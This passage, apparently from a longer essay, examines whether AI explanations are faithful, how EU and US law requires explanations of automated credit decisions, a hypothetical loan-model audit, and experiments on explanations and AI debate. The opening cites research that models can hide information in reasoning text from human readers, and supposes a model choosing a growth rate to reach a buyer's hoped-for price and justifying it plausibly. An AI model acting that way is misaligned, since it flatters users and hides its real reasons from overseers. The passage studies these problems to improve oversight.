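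Reasoning text can be incomplete or hard to read even when the model needs it to reach its answer. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can hide information in reasoning text in a form that human readers don't recognise. Knowing that the model needed a step also doesn't explain why the model chose it. Suppose a buyer asks a language model what a company is worth and mentions the price he is hoping for. The model writes out a valuation in ten steps, and the result depends on the growth rate in the second. The model could pick a rate that leads to the buyer's price, much as Claude picked a cosine of 0.8 to reach the user's 4, and then support it with a sensible sentence about the industry's prospects. A reviewer could confirm that the later steps follow from the growth rate and that the industry's prospects are as good as the text claims, but still not learn that the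 model would have picked a different rate if the buyer had hoped for a different price.

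## What the law asks explanations to do

Applicants rejected because of an automated score often have a legal right to an explanation in both the EU and the US. EU law will also require companies to equip the people who oversee some AI systems to interpret the systems' output. Most of these rules concern why a system gave an output or why an organisation made a decision. None of them requires anyone to explain why the world is as it is or what would happen if the applicant took some action, although lawmakers have sometimes hoped that people would learn this too.

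### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading EU case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman, known in court as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. A credit agency, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had carried out an automated assessment that found her not creditworthy enough. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision about them rests solely on automated processing. The agency told CK that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. It also gave her a score that showed very good credit standing.

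The explanation CK received therefore apparently described a different calculation from the one that lost her the contract. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not told her enough. When she tried to enforce that ruling, another court appointed an expert, who thought the agency should disclose the data it had used, its formula, the value it had given her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data were treated the same. The expert also wanted her to get a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the rest was true.

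The case reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, which ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful to the procedure used. A plausible account of why someone like CK might struggle to pay would not be enough, and neither would an accurate account of some other score. If the operator received a score from a different calculation, the agency has to explain that calculation.

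The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, which rules out both a complex formula and a description of every step. The Court of Justice suggested that the Austrian court could accept a statement of how far "a variation in the personal data" would have led to a different result. Such a statement is a counterfactual about the model, similar to those Wachter and colleagues had proposed with the GDPR in mind. A commentary on the Swiss banking-law site cdbf.ch cites their paper and calls the approach a good method.

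Langenbucher and Bauer, in *Explaining Credit Scores*, give the example of a customer who asks whether she would have got the contract with one fewer credit card. The answer would tell her something about the agency's model, but not whether giving up a card would make her more likely to pay her phone bill. That fits the judges' purpose, which was mainly to let people contest automated decisions. The judges' reasoning doesn't depend on explanations helping anyone get a better score later.

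Langenbucher and Bauer worry that companies will choose counterfactuals that make them look good. The bank that estimated pay from schooling and rent (C + 0.5R) lent to anyone whose estimate reached 1. It could truthfully tell an average applicant that she would have qualified with 1 more unit of schooling, or with 2 more units of rent. If the bank would rather not discuss rent, it will mention only schooling, and the applicant can't detect the omission without access to the model.

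The judgment offers some protection, because the explanation must let people understand which of their data the company used. The bank would have to mention rent, but it could play down how much rent mattered. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the material to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see. Langenbucher and Bauer would go further and have a neutral body inspect the models and produce standardised explanations. They also regret that customers have no right to the formula, since experts could have simplified it for them.

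### Reasons for refusing credit

US lenders have had to explain refusals for decades. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, by Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan, describes the rules as they stood in 2019. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns someone down must give specific reasons, in practice no more than four. Typical reasons are "length of employment" and "unable to verify income". The lender must disclose "the actual reasons for denial" and may not leave out a principal one, so US law also requires faithfulness.

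The official interpretation of Regulation B suggests two ways to find the principal reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. The principal reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below that average. Like a feature attribution, this measures distance from an average and does not show what would have changed the decision.

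The results can differ from those of a counterfactual search. Suppose an applicant at the same bank has 1 unit less schooling than average and pays average rent, so her estimate is −1. Compared with all applicants, she falls 1 point short on schooling and 0 on rent. Compared with those who only just passed, she falls about 1.44 points short on schooling and 0.56 on rent. Schooling is the principal reason in both comparisons. To reach an estimate of 1, she would need 2 more units of schooling or 4 more units of rent. Rent varies more than schooling, so when distances are scaled for this variation, the change in rent is only 1.63 and is the nearer counterfactual. The bank would give her schooling as the reason in its notice, while a counterfactual explanation of the same refusal would be that her rent was too low.

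Both explanations are true of the model, and neither calculation uses information about what would raise her pay. Barocas and colleagues compare principal reasons to a justification for the decision, and counterfactuals to guidance for the future. The word "justification" could mislead, because a lender has to report the reasons that produced the refusal even if they are poor reasons to expect a default.

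A notice can also be very brief. According to the official interpretation, lenders "need not describe how or why" a factor counted against someone, and may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The applicant then has to work out from what she knows about the world whether her residence was too short or too long. The bar chart in the experiment on disease risk left out the same kind of information, and most participants filled it in with an unsupported conclusion.

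Congress expected these notices to educate people. According to the legislative history that Barocas and colleagues quote, rejected applicants would learn "where and how their credit status is deficient", for example, that they had lived in the area only a short time. But "credit status" could mean either a person's standing with the lender or their ability to repay. Someone who has just moved to take a better job may lose points with the lender even though they have become more able to repay.

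### From an entry in a file to an action

Barocas and colleagues mainly object that both kinds of explanation assume a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. Sometimes it does, as when someone who learns that they have too much available credit can cancel a card. But people can raise their income in several ways, which affect other features differently. Someone who waits for a raise, unlike someone who changes jobs, also adds to their length of employment, so they may need a smaller raise than the explanation states.

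Which feature is more useful to mention also depends on how long each would take to change. Suppose an applicant would qualify with either $5,000 more income or six more months in the same job. If earning the raise would take six months of gruelling work, there is no point in trying, because the applicant would qualify by then anyway. If the applicant needs the loan now and could start a better-paid job immediately, income is the more useful feature to mention. The lender can't tell which to mention without knowing more about the applicant.

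People can translate entries into actions only because they already have some causal model in mind. Offering an explanation as advice also means assuming that an action that helps with this decision does no harm elsewhere in the person's life, and that the lender will still be using the same model when the person reapplies. The lender could easily have changed its model by the time an applicant finishes a two-year degree.

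Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender trying to give better advice would have to decide what is best for each applicant and collect more private information to do so. The lender could instead offer many explanations and let applicants choose, but enough explanations would reveal the model, which lenders want to keep secret.

This is a strong argument against treating a refusal notice as advice, but a much weaker one against the duty to send it. An applicant who wants to contest a decision needs facts about the model, even if those facts would be useless or harmful as advice. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski's point that people with a right to correction have to be able to see errors, and people with a right against discrimination have to see which factors the company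 used.

Suppose the bank's file lists an applicant's rent as average when it is really 2 units higher. The explanation "you would have got the loan if your rent had been 2 units higher" shows her which entry is wrong, although it would be bad advice for anyone whose rent really is average. Once the bank corrects the entry, her estimate rises to 1 and she gets the loan without changing anything in her life. Improvement-focused recourse, which recommends only actions that make a good outcome more likely, would not have mentioned rent.

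Nobody can become younger, so researchers who want "actionable" explanations leave out changes to age. But if a bank broke the law by considering age, an applicant needs to know that above all. BEUC also asks for "actionable" explanations, but mainly means ones that people can use to complain. A company that followed the researchers' definition could omit what BEUC wants people to see.

### Decisions and overseers under the AI Act

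The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions made by people. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation to explain the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". Article 86 does not apply where other EU law, such as the GDPR, already provides this right.

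Here the law requires an explanation of the organisation's decision, and the system's output may be only part of the reason for it. This matters when an overseer has misread the system. Suppose the caseworker from the earlier example believes that a family's telephone calls cause danger, and acts on that belief. If she explains her decision honestly, she will list the calls among its main elements. The family will then have a faithful account of her decision that contains a false claim about the world. She could also be wrong about her own reasons, like the shoppers who praised the stockings on the right.

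Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply high-risk systems in such a way that overseers are "enabled", among other things, to understand a system's capacities and limitations, to override it, and "to correctly interpret the high-risk AI system's output", taking into account the interpretation tools available. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) stresses that oversight should deal especially with risks that remain after a company has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality.

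The article does not define a correct interpretation. An overseer might need to know only that 0.10 is an estimated probability, or also which conclusions the attribution scores beside it can support. The article treats interpretation tools as a help and does not mention that people can misread them.

Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Relying too much on an explanation is a different mistake. An overseer who guards against automation bias could still reject a sound prediction because of an attribution score, as players in the lending game did.

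Article 14 has one stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt the police and border authorities. The reviewers must check whether the match is correct, and they could comply without knowing why the system produced it.

Most of these duties are not yet in effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules on high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates are now:

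| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 86, explaining individual decisions | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 14, for uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14, for products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Few people can probably rely on Article 86 yet, while the GDPR right that CK used already applies. The rule that classifies the Annex III uses as high-risk has been postponed, so a company could argue that Article 86 covers no systems until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts most systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin, unless someone later changes their design significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

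### What compliance leaves open

Meeting any one of these duties does not by itself show that readers have understood which question an explanation answered. An explanation can be faithful, concise and intelligible and still mislead. The sentence about Tom's penthouse is all three, and people in the experiments who read similar sentences had no trouble with the words.

Training could help, but the 2026 amendments weakened the duty to provide it. Organisations must now take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, but the European Parliament and Council added that they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". A company can therefore train its loan officers and give them faithful explanations without finding out whether they read the score an explanation gives to rent as a claim about what makes people repay.

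The rules described here also don't require companies to warn applicants that an explanation of a decision isn't advice, though they don't seem to forbid it. In the experiment with Tom, such a warning made people more cautious. Without one, an applicant who reads that her low rent counted against her might move to a more expensive flat and apply again after the bank has changed its model. She could be refused again while paying more rent, and she would probably have no complaint under these rules, because the bank's explanation was true when she received it.

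## How to check an AI advisor without mixing the questions

A bank can comply with all of these rules without knowing whether its AI advisor gives good advice. To find out, someone has to test separately what caused the advisor's output, whether the reasons it gives are true, and whether acting on them would help.

### Three questions and three tests

The overseer can find out what moved the output by changing an input and running the system again, as the engineer did when she typed "penthouse" into Tom's file. This requires access to the system but no knowledge of what determines salaries. To find out whether a stated reason is true, the overseer compares it with evidence from outside the system, such as payment records or a published study. Further output from the same model doesn't count, because the model could repeat its mistake. To find out whether acting would help, someone has to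 act in some cases and not in others, ideally choosing at random, or do a causal study that accounts for other differences between the cases.

| Question | Test | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What moved the advice? | Change an input and run the system again | Whether that input matters in reality |
| Is the stated reason true? | Compare it with outside evidence | Whether the system used it |
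| Would acting on it help? | Run a trial or a causal study | Whether the system used it, and how well it predicts |

Running a changed file takes a minute, searching old records may take a week, and a trial of a loan policy could take years. An overseer with ten minutes per case only has time for the first test, so the organisation has to do the other two in advance and give her the results. These results would also help overseers interpret a system's output correctly, which Article 14 of the AI Act requires that they be able to do. A general warning like the one in Tešić and Hahn's experiment takes much less work, but it doesn't identify which reasons a loan officer should doubt.

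### An invented loan audit

Suppose a bank uses a language model to advise its loan officers. (The numbers in this example are invented.) An auditor takes 200 files in which the model advised refusing the loan and cited the applicant's short employment history. In each file she replaces the short history with a long one, changes nothing else, and gives the file to the model in a new conversation. The advice changes to approval in 8 files, or 4% (95% interval about 2% to 8%). When she restores the original history and changes only the postcode, which the model never mentioned, the advice changes in 62 files, or 31% (about 25% to 38%).

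She also looks up the bank's past loans. Of the borrowers with short employment histories, 12% defaulted, compared with 6% of those with long ones. So the model's stated reason is true of the bank's borrowers, but it rarely affected the advice.

Neither result shows that a longer history would prevent anyone from defaulting. Suppose that default depends on the kind of work people do, and that 15% of seasonal workers and 5% of permanent employees default, however long they have been in their jobs. Suppose also that seasonal workers make up 70% of borrowers with short histories and 10% of those with long histories. The default rate would then be 0.7 × 15% + 0.3 × 5% = 12% for borrowers with short histories and 0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 5% = 6% for those with long ones. The bank's records would look the same as they do now, but a seasonal worker who waited another year before borrowing would be just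 as likely to default.

To test the advice to wait, the bank could randomly split applicants with short histories into two halves, lend to one half now, and ask the other to come back after another year in the same job. If both halves defaulted equally often, waiting would not reduce defaults, though a short history would still help predict them.

A gap of six percentage points in default rates could easily be due to chance with only 100 borrowers in each group, but almost certainly isn't with 1,000. The records also cover only people who got loans. Those approved despite a short history may have been unusually strong in other ways, and if so, the gap among all applicants would be larger.

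Even a true reason can be too weak to support the advice. If the bank earns €1,000 on each repaid loan and loses €5,000 on each default, it makes money on average as long as fewer than about 17% of borrowers default. If 12% of borrowers with a short history defaulted, the bank would still earn an average of €280 per loan, so a short history alone would be a poor reason to refuse anyone.

### Using one test in place of another

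A loan officer who saw only the default rates could easily conclude that the model refuses people because of their short histories. This is the world-to-model misreading, and it would leave the bank using a system that often decides by address. If he saw only the results of changing the postcodes, he might make the model-to-world misreading and conclude that living in certain districts makes people default.

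Applicants can make similar mistakes. Someone who learned the default rates might stay another year in a job she dislikes, hoping to become a safer borrower, although nobody has tested whether that works. The bank could also misuse the results of a trial. If staying longer in a job turned out to make no difference, the bank might delete employment history as irrelevant and lose a good predictor.

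Researchers also sometimes substitute one test for another. Afroogh and colleagues describe a study in which a language model assigned scanning protocols in neuroradiology. An attribution tool highlighted the words that mattered most to the model, and removing those words made it much less accurate. Experts found that the highlighted words often missed the clinically decisive concepts, and Afroogh and colleagues conclude that the highlights frequently misrepresented the model's reasoning. But the experts' knowledge of radiology can only show that these words are poor reasons for choosing a protocol. The model may well have relied on poor reasons, as the removal test suggests, and Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge this possibility elsewhere.

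### What to do about a stated reason

Once the overseer has tested whether a stated reason is true and whether the system used it, there are four possibilities:

| | Changing it changes the advice | Changing it leaves the advice the same |
|---|---|---|
| **The reason is true** | Check that it is lawful and strong enough to support the advice, then accept the advice if it is | Look for what did move the advice, and decide the case on evidence checked separately |
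| **The reason is false** | Reject the advice unless other evidence supports it, and look for other cases with the same error | Disregard the reason, look for what did move the advice, and assess the case afresh |

The table applies to one file at a time. The short history changed the advice in 8 of the auditor's 200 files. An officer can check whether it affects the advice in a particular file by changing the history and running the file again.

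Suppose the advice stays the same. The officer may still refuse the loan if he thinks the short history is a good enough reason, but he should record that reason as his own and not count the model's advice as support for it. He should also report what he found, since whatever influenced the advice in this file has probably affected files he will never see.

The postcode changes the advice in many files, so for those files it belongs in the left-hand column. Its row depends on whether people in the affected districts default more often than similar borrowers elsewhere, which the auditor has not checked. Even if they do, the bank may be breaking the law by using the postcode, for example if it stands in for ethnicity.

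Advice can be right even when the reason given for it is false. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study of news reliability in which 25% of GPT-4's explanations gave incorrect reasons for correct labels. Suppose the loan model's explanation includes the claim that self-employed people default more often, but the bank's records show that they don't. If changing "self-employed" to "employed" turns a refusal into an approval, the error affected this applicant and probably others. If the advice stays the same, it may depend on a sound reason missing from the explanation.

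### What single changes miss

In at least 130 of the 200 files, neither change affected the advice. Low income may explain some of these cases. But the model might also refuse anyone with either a short history or a certain postcode. If an applicant has both, changing one still leaves the other as a reason to refuse, so neither change alone would alter the advice, even though nothing else in the file matters.

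The 4% therefore measures how often the history was decisive with everything else unchanged. The auditor should also change both entries together. The two changes made separately altered the advice in at most 70 files, so if changing both altered it in 150, the history would matter much more than the 4% suggests. She can't test every combination, because 20 entries with two possible values each give more than a million versions of a file. She has to choose the combinations she has reason to suspect.

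Like independent sampling in SHAP, changing a single entry can produce an applicant who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with a twelve-year employment history. The auditor can avoid this by using values that occur among similar applicants. She could also change the age to match, but then she wouldn't know which change had affected the result.

The auditor also has to change a fact everywhere it appears in a file, including places like the starting date in an employer's letter, and rerun some unchanged files for comparison. If 3% of the unchanged files switched to approval, a 4% switch rate after changing the employment history would be almost no evidence that the change had an effect.

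### Explanations that help people check an answer

Most overseers don't have an audit like this and see only an explanation next to the advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that such explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. If a system claims only that there is a way through a maze, a person has to solve the maze to check. If the system also draws the path, anyone can quickly see whether it crosses a wall. This check works even if the drawing has nothing to do with how the system found the path.

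Fok and Weld support this with a table of 29 experimental tasks from earlier studies. For each task, they asked whether people working with an AI system did better than either the people or the system alone. The combination did better in all five tasks where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people verify the answer. It did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also did better when people saw only the system's answers and confidence scores, so the explanations may have added nothing.

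The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and the tasks differ in many other ways. The successful cases include mazes and trivia questions, while many of the unsuccessful ones involve predicting human behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which no explanation could let a judge verify in advance.

Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications, one of which is repaid while the other ends in default. It makes little sense to say that the loan officer was right to follow the AI system in one case and wrong in the other. They suggest asking instead whether the officer relied on whichever was more likely to be right, his own judgment or the system's, given what he could know at the time.

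Fok and Weld also think that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. That is convincing for mazes, but a loan officer who can't verify a prediction has to judge how far to trust the system in cases like this one, which requires knowing what it relies on. Faithful explanations therefore matter most to overseers who can't check the answer directly. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations can help people better understand a system's abilities over time, and can help with debugging and audits.

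### Experiments with evidence and opposing arguments

Giving people the evidence behind an answer is one way to help them verify it. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people review an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, such as the claim that windmills never produce as much energy as it takes to build them. Everyone could open the two documents the system had used. Some also saw a written explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of what made the system certain or uncertain.

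Participants chose to use the system's verdict 73% of the time when it was correct and 36% of the time when it was wrong. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed these rates. Participants reported using the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than anything else. But 83% of those without a written explanation opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. The explanations may have saved time, but they also replaced some of the checking.

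The documents are only partly outside evidence, since participants saw just the two that the system had used. They could check whether these supported the verdict, but not whether others contradicted it. The researchers also removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a source was respectable.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested explanations on people who mostly could not check the answers themselves. High-school graduates, 25 in each group, judged a model's answers to eight hard science and mathematics problems, half of which the model had got wrong.

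| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People who saw reasoning text accepted more correct answers than people who saw only the answer, and about as many wrong ones. These figures don't support the conclusion by Palod and colleagues that reasoning text makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. For people who saw arguments on both sides, the percentages correspond to 45 wrong answers accepted out of 96, compared with 52 out of 96 for people who saw only the answer. A difference of seven judgements could easily be chance.

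Participants said that 83% of the arguments in favour of the answer had helped them understand how the AI system reached it, compared with 56.5% of the reasoning texts. But a different model had written the arguments afterwards, so they couldn't describe how the first model reached its answer. Some participants may have meant only that they now saw how one could get the answer. Even so, an overseer who used such ratings to choose an explanation would choose the one least connected to how the model reached its answer.

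*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations that address what the reader probably thinks. The 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. For Natalie, who wants stronger muscles and more flexibility, the system suggested pilates. An ordinary explanation listed the advantages of pilates. A contrastive one first stated that many people would choose resistance training, then explained that pilates does more for flexibility.

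Participants later did five similar tasks without help. After adjustment for initial performance, those who had seen contrastive explanations got 47% right, compared with 39% for those who had seen ordinary ones and 32% for those who had worked without AI throughout. While the system was helping them, however, the two explanation groups were about equally accurate (56% and 58%), and both followed 58% of the wrong suggestions.

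People therefore learned something about exercise but got no better at noticing the system's mistakes. The experiment's design partly explains this. When the researchers made the system suggest a wrong exercise, they chose one that laypeople tend to pick, and the contrastive explanation compared it with another wrong exercise that was even worse. The explanation could give a true reason for preferring the first to the second, but that reason wasn't why the system had suggested it. A useful follow-up would test whether people catch more mistakes when the explanation compares the wrong exercise with the right one.

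Explanations can also help and harm at the same time. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to classify prices with the help of a fallible AI system and showed some of them feature-based explanations. The explanations made the system seem more transparent, which was directly associated with fewer cases of people switching from a correct judgement to a wrong recommendation. But the explanations were also associated with more trust in the system's competence and a greater tendency to hold it responsible, and both of these were associated with more such mistakes.

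The researchers assigned only the explanations, so the link between trust and mistakes is an association. Anyone who wanted to reduce mistakes by lowering people's trust would first need to test the idea in an experiment that changed trust.

### Judges who know less than the system

Overseers often know less about a subject than the system they are checking. One proposal for such cases is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They chose participants so that about half started with a false belief about the topic.

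Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Among people who questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one assigned answer, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change. The debate group had more room to improve because it started lower, and with two possible answers, 57.6% is not far above guessing. The debate group's percentages are consistent with 92 people, which would give the 57.6% a 95% interval of about 47% to 68%.

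Combining several people's judgements in a vote that gave more weight to confident judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

The results for AI judges were mixed. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues describe earlier research in which debate helped judges when the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't see, but was not consistently better than letting judges answer on their own when the debaters had no such advantage.

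These experiments test whether judges find the truth. The judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), who could question the debaters, likewise decided whether a claim was true or false. In both designs, the researchers assigned each debater its position. A judge who correctly decides that supersonic airliners once carried passengers has learned something about aviation, but the model argued for that answer because the researchers told it to.

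Two models could similarly debate whether an applicant is likely to repay a loan. The judge might be right to accept the better argument even if neither side mentions the postcode that influenced the bank's model. A debater could bring up the postcode, but it would have to cite a test of how the model's output changes when the postcode is changed, and more argument can't replace that test.

### Verifying answers instead of explaining them

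Afroogh and colleagues would largely stop giving end users explanations generated after the fact. They propose that experts test a system's output against established knowledge and real outcomes, certify the system for particular uses, and keep checking it. Other people could then rely on the certified system as patients rely on paracetamol, which doctors prescribed for decades based on clinical tests without fully understanding how it worked.

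One objection is that experts could check the explanations too. Afroogh and colleagues reply that an expert who approves an unfaithful explanation only lends it authority. This is a good reply if the expert checks whether the explanation makes medical sense, since that tests its plausibility. It doesn't apply if the expert changes the inputs and watches the output. That test doesn't require the system to explain itself, and it fits Afroogh and colleagues' emphasis on observable behaviour.

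A system that gives right answers for reasons that will stop working is a harder problem for their proposal. One of their own examples is sepsis prediction models that turned out to detect patterns in how the hospital worked rather than signs of the disease. They blame explanations for making doctors rely on these models too much, but checking the predictions against outcomes could also have made the models look sound.

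Suppose that 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have sepsis, and that a model raises an alarm whenever a doctor has ordered a blood culture. Doctors order one for 90 of the patients with sepsis and for 60 of the others. The model catches 90% of cases, and an expert who compares its alarms with the final diagnoses could reasonably certify it. The doctors then start to trust the model and wait for its alarm before ordering a blood culture, so the alarm never sounds.

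Afroogh and colleagues could reply that certification should include tests in many different settings. That would help. Testing the model at a hospital that orders a blood culture for every patient would expose the fault at once, because the model would raise an alarm for everyone. But an expert who doesn't know what the model responds to has no particular reason to choose that hospital. Paracetamol is different because patients' bodies will respond to it next year much as they do now, whereas a hospital can change its procedures in a week.

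The dispute is narrower than it first appears, because Afroogh and colleagues want developers to keep studying how models work, and Fok and Weld limit their argument to individual decisions. If people will use a system again under new conditions, someone needs to know what its answers depend on, but it doesn't have to be the person who handles each case.

Checking outcomes isn't enough when a model advises a bank on loans. A default may take years to happen, and if the bank follows the model's advice, it never learns whether the 200 refused applicants would have repaid. It could find out about some of them by lending to a small random share of the people the model would refuse. The model might also be refusing applicants because they live in a district where many people lost their jobs when a factory closed. Its advice could be accurate today and wrong a year after a new employer moves in.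 The bank would not learn this from records of past defaults in time, but an auditor who knew that changing the postcode altered 31% of the refusals would know to check what had changed in that district.
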